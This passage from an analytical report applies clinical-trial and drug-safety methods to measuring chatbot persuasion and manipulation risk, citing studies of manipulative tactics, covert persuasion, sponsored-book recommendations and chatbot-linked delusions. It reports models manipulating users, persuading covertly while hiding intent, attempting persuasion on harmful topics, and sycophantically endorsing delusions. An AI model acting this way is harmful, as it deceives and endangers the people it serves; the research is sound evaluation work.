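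People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it smeared an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are correlations, and the team did not correct them for the number of comparisons. A model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting, so the tactic may be a result of the failure to persuade rather than its cause.

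The team also generated conversations with simulated users. The model used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of these replies when told to manipulate and 22.3% when not, compared with 30.3% and 8.8% with real people. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how real and simulated users behave. They could also give the model more aggressive instructions when no person would read the replies, which may explain some of the gap. Telling the model to manipulate roughly tripled the rate in both settings. Simulated users may therefore be good enough for comparing two versions of a model, as the first stage of the illustrative protocol does, but not for checking whether a model stays below a fixed limit.

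Even a comparison between versions can mislead if the judge detects a smaller share of one model's tactics. Suppose an old model uses tactics in 63% of replies and a new one in 65%. The judge catches 90% of the old model's tactics but only 87% of the new model's, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies from both. It would flag about 58.6% of the old model's replies and 58.3% of the new model's, so the new model would look slightly better even though it uses tactics more often. Collecting more conversations would not fix this error. These figures adapt an example from Schultzberg.

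Results also differed by country. On public policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often than British and American participants, but were more likely to take the actions offered to them. The country figures combine people who talked with the model and people who read cards, so the differences may partly reflect different habits in answering surveys or spending a bonus. They are still a reason not to use attitudes in one country to predict actions in another.

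### From willingness to harm

A developer can measure manipulation at several points on the way to harm: whether the model agrees to try, which tactics it uses, how far people's attitudes shift, whether the shift lasts, what people then do, and whether they end up worse off. The early measurements are cheap and safe, so it would help if they predicted the later ones.

For the research organisation FAR.AI, Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested how willing models are to attempt persuasion, including on harmful subjects (*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, 2025). They told models to persuade a simulated user of 600 claims, ranging from "cake is better than pie" to the claim that the user should abduct people for ransom. Another model then judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. Many leading models tried even on the most harmful subjects. In results published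 in August 2025, Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, made an attempt in about 30% of the worst cases. After Kowal and colleagues told Google their results, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 had an attempt rate at least 50 percentage points lower on extreme subjects.

One reason given for testing whether models attempt to persuade is that attempts matter in themselves, because even a low success rate would be serious for terrorism, and an attempt that seems to fail may still leave someone in doubt. The test involved no real people, so it exposed no one to the models' arguments, but it also can't show whether more willing models are more persuasive.

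A refusal is more informative than an attempt, because a model can't talk anyone into something it refuses to argue for, but this holds only as long as the model keeps refusing. GPT-4o originally refused on 10 to 40% of the clearly harmful subjects, but almost never did after the researchers trained it on harmful examples. Refusal rates also don't measure how often a problem arises. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that refusal rates and similar measures are often confused with real-world outcomes. It suggests multiplying the share of requests that a model accepts by how often users make such requests.

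The DeepMind experiments directly tested the link from tactics to attitudes and found it weak on public policy. Other experiments tested whether changes in attitude last. In earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues on British politics, roughly 40% of the immediate change remained after a month, and in their later experiments with debaters, most of the change had faded after several months. But in an earlier experiment by Costello and colleagues, the drop in belief in conspiracy theories after a conversation with a model was just as large two months later.

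An immediate rating can still be a good surrogate when effects fade, as long as the same share of each effect remains. If 40% of every effect remained, a model with twice the immediate effect would also have twice the lasting effect, and a regulator could adjust the limit to match. But the share seems to depend on the subject. A 5-point shift on a tax policy and a 5-point shift on a conspiracy theory could fade by very different amounts.

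An immediate gain may even come before a loss. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether news items were real, discuss them with a chatbot and then immediately judge new items alone. The 67 people in the final analysis did this three times over four weeks. The chatbot raised their accuracy on the items they discussed by 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on the new items fell by 15.3 points from the first session to the last.

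That could mean people came to depend on the chatbot, but the evidence is thin. Their accuracy at the start of a session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance. Rani and colleagues mention fatigue as another possible explanation. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so there was no control group to show whether people would have got worse anyway. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is stronger evidence against relying on first impressions, since people's attachment to the models grew while their liking for them fell.

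The evidence linking attitudes to actions is mixed. The DeepMind study allows six comparisons with the cards, two for each subject. On a logarithmic scale, the odds ratios for strengthened beliefs account for about 94% of the variation in the odds ratios for spending money, but only 13% of the variation for petitions and requests to see an adviser. The 94% rests on very few comparisons, each pair shares a control group, and most of the match comes from differences between the three subjects, so it may be an effect of pooling. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the strategy that changed attitudes the most increased signing the least.

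The step from actions to harm is the hardest to study in a trial. Akbulut and colleagues considered it unethical to cause real harm, so participants could seem to lose only a small bonus at most. Such a trial can show that a model gets people to give up money, but not whether they would follow the same advice with their pension.

### Which changes count as harm?

A shift on a rating scale can be good or bad for the person. When Costello and colleagues' model talked people out of conspiracy theories, it moved them by more than 10 points, and most of them ended up with more accurate beliefs. If the illustrative protocol set a limit of 5 points, a regulator would stop a model with an effect that large. The DeepMind experiments also don't show whether a shift was good or bad for the person. In finance, the model argued for a steady fund to some people and a risky fund to others, and either fund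 can be a reasonable choice for some people.

A trial could use choices that have a right answer. For example, researchers could offer people two funds that hold the same shares but charge different fees, and count only moves towards the more expensive fund as harmful. A model that explained the fees well and moved people to the cheaper one would then get a good score.

Political questions rarely have a right answer, so Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, compare a model's influence with the results of deliberative polls, which they consider a fair process. Organisers of these polls survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. If a model moves people's opinions in roughly the same direction as deliberation does, its influence is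 less likely to be improper. This comparison doesn't require people to agree in advance on which side is right.

The experiment covered 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, climate policy, voting and the rules for chatbots, taken from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The 4,088 participants talked with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, none of which had been told to persuade. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals, and the rest chatted about travel.

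Across the proposals, the average change in opinion after a conversation was positively related to the average change in the polls. This relationship was statistically significant both for the proposals about chatbots and for the others, but there was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar influence, although participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities, such as how enjoyable it was. A user's rating of a conversation would therefore be another poor surrogate.

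The results differed clearly from those of the polls in one way. The polls had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while conversations with the models left it almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, whereas people in a discussion group meet others who disagree. They did not test this explanation.

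A match with the polls is weak evidence that a model is harmless. The model could move people in the same direction by citing invented statistics, and an average match could hide serious harm to a few users. A mismatch doesn't prove manipulation, because the model may have better information than the poll's briefing material, or the facts may have changed since the poll, which is why Hewitt and colleagues excluded immigration. They recommend investigating large differences one by one and warn developers against training models to match the polls. They would be especially concerned about a mismatch that benefits the model's maker, such as its chatbot turning people against AI chatbot rules that citizens had come to support after discussing them.

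## Do trial effects carry over to ordinary use?

In almost all of these experiments, researchers decided who talked with a model and what they talked about, but in ordinary use people decide both for themselves. Someone can use a chatbot every day for two months without mentioning taxes, and most people who get a text from a political campaign ignore it. Other people seek advice, as when they ask a shopping assistant to recommend a novel. How much of a trial's effect carries over depends largely on whether people never raise the topic, ignore the message, or ask for advice.

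### Efficacy and effectiveness

Medical researchers call the effect of a treatment under favourable conditions its efficacy, and its effect in ordinary care its effectiveness. In an efficacy trial of the blood pressure pill, researchers might exclude patients with other serious illnesses, supply the pill free and phone people who forget to take it. Suppose the pill lowers blood pressure by 10 units in patients who take it every day. If half the patients stop taking it once nobody phones them, the average drop among everyone with a prescription is about 5 units, even though the pill still works as well in those who take it.

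Researchers measure effectiveness with pragmatic trials. They enroll the kinds of patients who would normally get the drug, let doctors treat them as usual, and compare everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to the alternative. They include patients assigned to the drug who never take it, because some patients won't take it in ordinary use either.

Nearly all persuasion experiments measure efficacy, meaning the effect under controlled conditions, since researchers pay participants to listen. In ordinary use, people usually give less attention to an argument they didn't ask for, but they may also use the same chatbot for months and come to trust it. A short experiment could therefore overstate or understate the effect.

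### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Researchers have rarely tested covert AI persuasion outside surveys, partly for ethical reasons. One team placed AI accounts on the discussion site Reddit but stopped after a backlash. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) could only analyse the tactics those accounts had used.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports the best test of carry-over so far, a preregistered field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

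Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy, or about 0.9 and 9 points on a 0 to 100 agreement scale with a standard deviation of 25.

In the open conversation, people from the same pool changed their minds when a chatbot argued with them directly. Unusually stubborn participants, or a policy on which nobody changes their mind, therefore can't explain the small effect. The difference must come from how people encountered the persuasion. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations.

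The margin of error for the covert effect is roughly ±0.05 standard deviations, assuming equal groups of about 1,050 people and a correlation of 0.8 between first and last ratings. The effect could therefore be zero or as high as 0.09, which is still only a quarter of the effect of the open conversation. The correlation is probably lower over eight weeks, which would widen the range a little.

We can't tell from the average why the effect was small. If everyone discussed the policy with the chatbot, its covert arguments must have been very weak. But if only one person in ten raised it, an effect of 0.34 standard deviations on those people would also give an average of 0.034, and the covert chatbot would have been about as persuasive as the open one when the policy came up. A regulator should worry much more about the second possibility, because some subjects come up far more often than economic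 policy.

Timing may also have widened the gap. The open conversation came after people had used the chatbot, so its effect probably had less time to fade than the effect of an argument from the first week.

The experiment tested whether a chatbot could influence people on one political question, and only against what they already believed. Strengthening an existing belief may be easier. The chatbot also did not bring up the topic itself, whereas a company could build one that does. Kalla did not test whether a chatbot can make users emotionally dependent, steer their purchases or nudge them on 50 subjects at once. Even a small average effect can matter at scale. If the 1-point shift is real, a company that produced it across 100 million users would change the answers of about a million people, though it might get caught.

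### Multiplying reach by effect

Before this experiment, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had argued that researchers were studying only half of persuasion. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they divide it into two steps: a voter first has to receive a message, and only then can accept or reject it. In symbols, the average effect on everyone a persuader targets is

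E = r × d

where r is the share of them who have the conversation and d is the average effect on those who do. This assumes that people who ignore the invitation don't change their minds.

Chen and colleagues recruited 5,198 people for an experiment on whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Some participants talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that they should, and sent it a median of four messages. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

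A second experiment, with 5,267 people and three policies, compared a newer Claude model with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds and again found no advantage for the chatbot. That result is out of date, because *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which covered 19,145 people, found that newer models outperform campaign ads. Better models raise d, but they don't necessarily make people more willing to start a conversation.

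To measure r, Chen and colleagues bought ads on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (about 0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. If the chatbot had a lasting effect of 5 points on those who used it, the average effect across everyone who saw the ad would be 0.04 points. At the same rates, a campaign that reached 130 million people, about half of American adults, would gain about 57,000 votes. The researchers regard this as a possible upper limit, because people tend to respond more to a university than to other advertisers.

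Simon cites estimates from Chen and colleagues that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per vote and video ads cost $100. Chen and colleagues assumed that an ad would keep only 1% of its experimental effect in the real world, while the chatbot would keep all of it. The 1% was the lowest guess from 12 experts, and the median was 14%. At 14%, the ads would cost about $7 per vote. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost about $340 to $530 per vote. The experts were judging video ads, so nobody knows whether 14% is right for chatbots, but the published figures may overstate chatbots' value for money. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions as limitations.

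### The 2026 campaigns

American campaigns tried chatbots on voters in the 2026 midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI". Campaigns give the chatbots approved material and instructions for engaging people. A chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about, and it sometimes tries to change their minds.

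Few voters took part. One campaign found that 1.7% of the people it targeted replied, according to Tadepalli, and only 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Suppose a conversation moves people by 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The average effect on everyone the campaign texted is then

0.017 × 8 = 0.136

or about 0.14 points. If only the most engaged fifth of those who replied felt the full effect and nobody else moved at all, it would be less than 0.03 points. A model as persuasive as the ones that beat champion debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could raise the 8 to 13, and the average would still be only 0.22 points.

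NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that a company selling AI texting put its reply rate at 5 to 10%, and that 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%. A reply can be as short as "stop", so the lower figure is probably closer to r, the share of people who engage with the chatbot. At 1%, the average effect is 0.08 points, and at 10% it is 0.8. The disinformation researcher Ethan Porter told The Spokesman-Review in December 2025 that it would be very hard to get people to engage with these chatbots outside experiments.

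Tadepalli's main evidence that study effects don't carry over is the midterm election result. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, with about 90% of that coming from Republicans, who lost badly. If the ads had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

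Tadepalli also points to influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli argues that studies test persuasion in "easy-mode" because participants volunteer their attention, may not hold their views strongly and trust the chatbot by default.

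The election results are weak evidence for this because they could not reveal an effect as small as the 0.14 points expected from the texting example. Pollsters can miss by several points for reasons unrelated to AI, and a four-point error is about 30 times as large as that effect. There is also no control group, so Republicans might have lost by even more without the ads, or the ads might have put voters off. Any persuasion before the final polls would already appear in them, so comparing polls with results could only reveal a late change. Most of the money also went on ads, which don't answer a voter's doubts as a chatbot does, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of conversations.

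Researchers can detect effects this small with a control group, but they need very large groups. In a study of ordinary campaign texts described by Northeastern University (2026), the messages raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 percentage points compared with people who received none. Nobody could have spotted that difference from the election results alone. To detect a 0.14-point change in opinion under the assumptions used earlier for dose trials, researchers would need about 500,000 people in each group, or about 180,000 with a good baseline rating from each person.

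Still, the midterms are evidence against the most alarming predictions. If AI had let one party's campaigns move the whole electorate by 10 points, observers would probably have noticed. The evidence on influence operations is also useful, but for estimating r. An operation can fail because nobody reads its messages, even if they would have persuaded anyone who did.

### When the user starts the conversation

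Low reach protects people much less when they go to the persuader for help, as shoppers do. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers of eBooks to choose a book from a real catalogue and receive it after the study. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better on average than the rest.

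Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards, they said whether they had noticed any promotion and, if so, which products the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the products they named that were sponsored. Participants who reported noticing no promotion scored zero.

| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
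|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no clear difference to how often people chose one. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised that rate by 34.4 percentage points, and the labels did not significantly reduce its influence. The chatbot was less persuasive when it also had to hide its intent, but people still chose sponsored books 13.8 points more often than with the neutral chatbot, and 85% of them reported no bias.

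Whether this influence harmed anyone is less clear. When Salvi and colleagues offered $1 in place of the book, 30 to 39% of people in each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had used a persuading chatbot. So some people regretted their choice once they knew this, but most who had kept the book still wanted it.

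The study also shares a weakness with the political experiments, since the researchers assigned everyone to an interface and a task. Real shoppers can ignore a recommendation, read reviews elsewhere or buy nothing. But r is far higher for shopping than for campaign texts. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 23% of American consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. If each of them had made one choice with a persuading chatbot instead of a neutral one, and the experimental effect had carried over in full, then

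0.23 × 34.4 = 7.9

so about 8 in every 100 consumers would have switched to a sponsored product. This is a share of people and not a shift on an opinion scale, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.14 points for campaign texts. It does show how much depends on who starts the conversation. Even if only a tenth of the effect survived outside the experiment, a retailer would notice it in its sales.

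Several differences between the studies could plausibly explain the contrast with Kalla's result. Everyone in the shopping study raised the subject, because their task was to choose a book. Few of them probably had firm views about which unfamiliar book to read, while Kalla's chatbot argued against an opinion people already held. The shopping chatbot also chose which books to show, so it could influence the decision without winning an argument. A chatbot that recommends pension funds would have the same advantages, and much more money would be at stake.

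Politics can also come up at the user's request. For CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states put the same election questions to their own accounts in the last days before the midterms. The questions included ones about the candidates' positions and requests for voting advice. Participants asked each question twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off, and two AI judges rated the answers for partisan slant. The answers depended on who was asking. The audit did not measure whether they changed anyone's vote, but a voter who asks for advice has already chosen to engage, which campaign texts rarely get people to do.

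Tadepalli's argument is about people and organisations that use AI to send messages. Tadepalli explicitly excludes an AI that controls what a platform recommends, so the argument doesn't cover these cases.

### What a phase III trial would have to randomise

The long trial in the illustrative protocol is a pragmatic trial because it compares the new model with the old one in ordinary use. The researchers should therefore compare everyone assigned to each model, including people who never raise a risky subject. As with Kalla's average, a finding of no difference could mean either that the new model is no more persuasive than the old one or that it seldom had an opportunity to persuade.

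To separate the two, researchers could also randomise how often the subject comes up, for example by sending half the users of each model a neutral reminder that they can ask it about their pension. Suppose 10% of people ask about pensions without the reminder and 30% with it, and the new model shifts preferences by 0.8 points more than the old one without the reminder and 2.4 points more with it. The reminder led an extra 20% of people to ask and widened the gap by 1.6 points, so the new model's extra effect on those people is 1.6 / 0.2, or 8 points. This estimates d for people who needed a reminder, who may be easier or harder to persuade than people who ask unprompted. Researchers can get r from the usage records.

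The trial also has to vary the model's goal. In the field experiment and the shopping study, the researchers told the chatbots to persuade people. Testing a model without such instructions measures the influence it has on its own, but not the influence it would have if an advertiser or political group wrote its instructions. Some participants should get a version with a commercial or political goal, with an ethical limit on what it may try to sell. Within that group, the researchers should randomise whether the model pursues its goal openly or covertly, since this made a large difference in the shopping study.

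Telling people that a chatbot aims to persuade them can also change the result. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this with British policy issues. When participants were told of this aim before the conversation and shown the chatbot's actual instructions, its effect fell from 12.6 points to 6.3. Telling people only that they were talking with an AI made no difference. The researchers had picked issues on which AI had been especially persuasive before, so 12.6 points is higher than a typical issue would give. The "Sponsored" labels in the shopping study had no such clear effect, perhaps because a label on a book reveals less than a full set of instructions, or because people mind less when a shop promotes something. A trial has to use the disclosure that the released product will have, or randomise participants across several kinds so that only those that work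 are approved.

Memory needs the same treatment if the chatbot's answers depend on what it has stored about the user. The researchers should also analyse politics, purchases and personal advice separately. They should recruit in every country where the developer plans a release, because Indian, British and American participants responded differently in DeepMind's experiments.

Researchers can randomise several of these conditions in the same people, so a participant who gets the new model can also get a reminder and a disclosure, but the sample still has to be large. Detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, as in Kalla's experiment, takes about 4,900 people per version of the model, again with a correlation of 0.8. The protocol's 10,000 volunteers are just enough for two versions, and adding a third with an advertiser's goal would bring the total to nearly 15,000. Detecting the 1.6-point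 difference in the pension example would take about 11,000 people for two versions, because researchers have to compare the gap between the models with the reminder to the gap without it.

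## Rare severe harms and adverse event reports

A trial can be large enough to detect a small average shift in opinion and still miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000. If 5,000 people used each version of a model, there would be a 61% chance that nobody using a given version suffered such a harm, yet it would affect 1,000 of 10 million users. Drug regulators have the same problem, so they work out what a trial can rule out and rely on reports from doctors and patients for much of the rest.

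### What a trial with no cases rules out

Suppose a harm strikes each participant independently with probability p. The probability that it strikes none of n participants is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that remains plausible after a trial with no cases, statisticians look for the value of p at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

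p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| People exposed, with no cases | Highest rate left open at 95% confidence | Cases among 10 million users at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 30,000 |
| 6,700 | 1 in 2,200 | 4,500 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 3,000 |
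| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

About 6,700 people talked with the model in the nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. Even if none of them came to serious harm, the experiments could have missed a harm that affects 1 in 2,200 people. Only about half the participants talked with the version instructed to manipulate, so the figure for that version is about 1 in 1,100. Each person had just one conversation, and the risk from a year of daily use may be much greater.

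The rule assumes that researchers notice every case. If they notice only one in five, the limit rises from 1 in 2,200 to about 1 in 450. That could easily happen in a study that ends with a survey, because a participant who falls ill a week later has no reason to tell the researchers. Even when researchers learn of harms, they may not publish them. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator of drugs and medical devices, cites a review of trials of digital mental health tools in its *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025). Only 26% of the trials reported adverse events in their main publication.

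The rule also doesn't help with harms that occur anyway. In a trial with thousands of people, some will become depressed or lose money whatever chatbot they use, so researchers have to compare the groups. For rare events, the number of people they need in each group is approximately

n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups, and the other settings are those used earlier for dose trials. Detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 people per group.

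### When a clean result is good evidence

Kaur's paper is about red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to produce harmful output. Kaur shows that how much a test proves when it finds nothing depends on how common the harm is. Developers often report such results and critics often reply that they prove nothing, and either side can be right.

The argument compares a worrying rate, p, with an acceptable one, r × p, where r is between 0 and 1. A clean result multiplies the odds of the worrying rate by

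Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np(1 − r))

A value near 1 means the result provides almost no evidence. The strength of the evidence depends mainly on np, the expected number of cases in the trial at the worrying rate. If np is large, a trial would be unlikely to find no cases at that rate, so finding none is strong evidence against it. If np is far below 1, the trial would probably have found no cases at either rate.

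The same calculation works for people as for prompts. Suppose a regulator thinks the worrying rate and half that rate are equally likely, then learns that 6,700 people used the model with no cases.

| Worrying rate | Acceptable rate | Probability of the worrying rate after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 42% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 49% |

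The trial nearly settles the question for the most common harm but barely changes the odds for the rarest. Kaur calculates that if the worrying rate is 1 in 10,000, it takes about 46,000 independent tests to cut the odds that the harm occurs at that rate tenfold. With a ceiling of 100,000 tests, a clean result can't halve the odds once the worrying rate is below about 1 in 72,000. That many tests is modest for automated prompts but enormous for a trial with people.

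For very rare harms, finding one case is stronger evidence than finding none. In a trial of 6,700 people, this holds when the worrying rate is below about 1 in 9,700. At much lower rates, one case nearly doubles the odds that the true rate is the worrying one, while finding none barely changes them. But a participant's breakdown may have nothing to do with the chatbot, whereas a harmful reply is plainly the model's output. One case in a trial of people is therefore weaker evidence than Kaur's formula suggests, unless researchers can establish what caused it.

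The tests also have to be independent. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 people could have about 20 conversations each, or roughly 40,000 in total. These provide fewer than 40,000 independent chances to detect a rare harm, because someone who is unharmed by one conversation is likely to be unharmed by the next. A standard correction divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per person and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ were 0.5, the 40,000 conversations would count as about 3,900 independent ones.

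### The people most at risk

A larger sample doesn't help if the trial excludes the people whom the model would harm. Suppose 1% of users are vulnerable to delusions, one in 100 of them develops one while using a chatbot, and nobody else does. The rate among all users is 1 in 10,000. A trial that screens out vulnerable people will find no cases, even with a million participants. As Kaur points out, finding no cases in a test sets no upper limit on harm in ordinary use unless there is good reason to think that the test resembles ordinary use.

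Studies often exclude children and people with a serious mental illness, for good reasons, but both groups use chatbots. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm to mental health that people linked to chatbots. Of the 95 people who described their own experience, 12 were under 18 and 52 had a psychiatric diagnosis. A trial of healthy adults would have excluded more than half of these 95 people. This doesn't establish that a diagnosis raises the risk, since people who already have a doctor may be more willing to report a problem.

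The accounts also suggest that harm can take longer to develop than most trials last. Among the 64 accounts that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months, while the illustrative protocol's trial in ordinary use lasts three months.

### From a report to a signal

Some drug harms are discovered only when doctors report unusual cases. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took around 1960, caused limb defects in their babies. In response, the UK set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964. According to the MHRA's *Privacy policy* for the scheme, it collects voluntary reports of suspected harms from health professionals, patients and carers to give early warning that a product may need further investigation. MHRA doctors, pharmacists and scientists assess the reports alongside trial data and the medical literature.

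A report usually arrives as a story, such as "my brother has stopped sleeping and thinks his chatbot is a god". A coder translates it into standard terms, here insomnia and a religious delusion, so that staff can count it with similar reports. The coder also records whether the event was serious, for example because it led to a hospital stay or a death. Delusions are harder to code than rashes. Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each of the 185 accounts and agreed on how to rate delusions in only 71% of them, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

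An assessor then asks whether the product caused the event in this case. They check whether the event began after the person started using the product, eased when they stopped and returned when they started again, and whether an illness or another drug could explain it. These checks are harder to apply to chatbots. A delusion may persist after the person deletes the app, and an assessor would not ask them to reinstall it as a test. The illness may also cause the chatbot use, because someone who is becoming ill may stop sleeping and spend whole nights talking to a chatbot. However, an assessor can often read the conversation, and there is no comparable record of what a drug did.

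With enough reports, a regulator can look for patterns that no single case would reveal. The usual method is disproportionality analysis, which asks whether one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a product. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Reports of delusions | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Other chatbots | 60 | 1,140 | 1,200 |

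Delusions account for 30 of the 200 reports about chatbot A (15%) and 60 of the 1,200 reports about the others (5%). Dividing 15% by 5% gives a proportional reporting ratio of 3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.0 to 4.5. Drug safety staff would normally treat a ratio this high, based on this many cases, as a signal worth investigating.

A ratio of 3 doesn't mean that chatbot A is three times as dangerous. If its maker started handling complaints about wrong answers itself, the 170 other reports might fall to 70, and the ratio would double to 6 with no increase in delusions. A television programme about chatbot A and delusions could also raise the ratio by prompting more reports. If every chatbot caused delusions at the same rate, the ratio would be about 1 for each of them, and the method would miss the harm. To find a harm that all chatbots share, the regulator would have to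 compare them with something else, such as search engines or video games.

### Thirty reports out of how many?

Most people who suffer a harm never report it, and nobody knows what share do. The 30 reports of delusions would represent 300 cases if one in ten people reported them, and 30,000 if one in 1,000 did.

To calculate a risk from the number of cases, a regulator also needs a denominator, the number of people who used the product. With 3 million users, 300 cases would be a risk of 1 in 10,000, and 30,000 cases would be 1 in 100. Drug regulators can get a rough denominator from prescription records, but only a chatbot's developer knows how many people use it, for how long and for what.

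*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15%, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Nobody outside the company has validated these numbers, and they include people who would have been ill without a chatbot. They are still useful for scale, because voluntary reports from a support group don't show how common the problem is. The survey behind the 185 accounts collected 237 responses in six months.

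### 185 accounts and 19 sets of logs

The 185 accounts came from an online form run by the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them. Ninety were second-hand, mostly from relatives and partners. The raters found delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. Just over half of all the accounts mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned the breakdown of a relationship, and 17% mentioned the loss of a job. Four relatives or friends described a death by suicide.

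Morrin and colleagues call this preliminary signal detection and say it can't establish how common the harms are or what caused them. The form may also have influenced the answers, because the version for relatives and friends listed delusions among the harms to tick and asked whether the person had said the AI was conscious, alive or real. Belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme among the delusions, appearing in 47 of the 102.

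Most of the harms with a known date began between April and September 2025, a cluster that resembles a drug safety signal. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and also gave ChatGPT a memory that carried over between conversations. But more people were using chatbots by then, and the form opened in August, when people would have remembered harms from the previous few months best. An investigator would need to know how many people used each version before blaming the update.

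Chat logs can show what the chatbot wrote. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained logs from 19 people who, by their own account or their family's, had been psychologically harmed by using chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so a language model labelled them using 28 categories and the researchers checked a sample.

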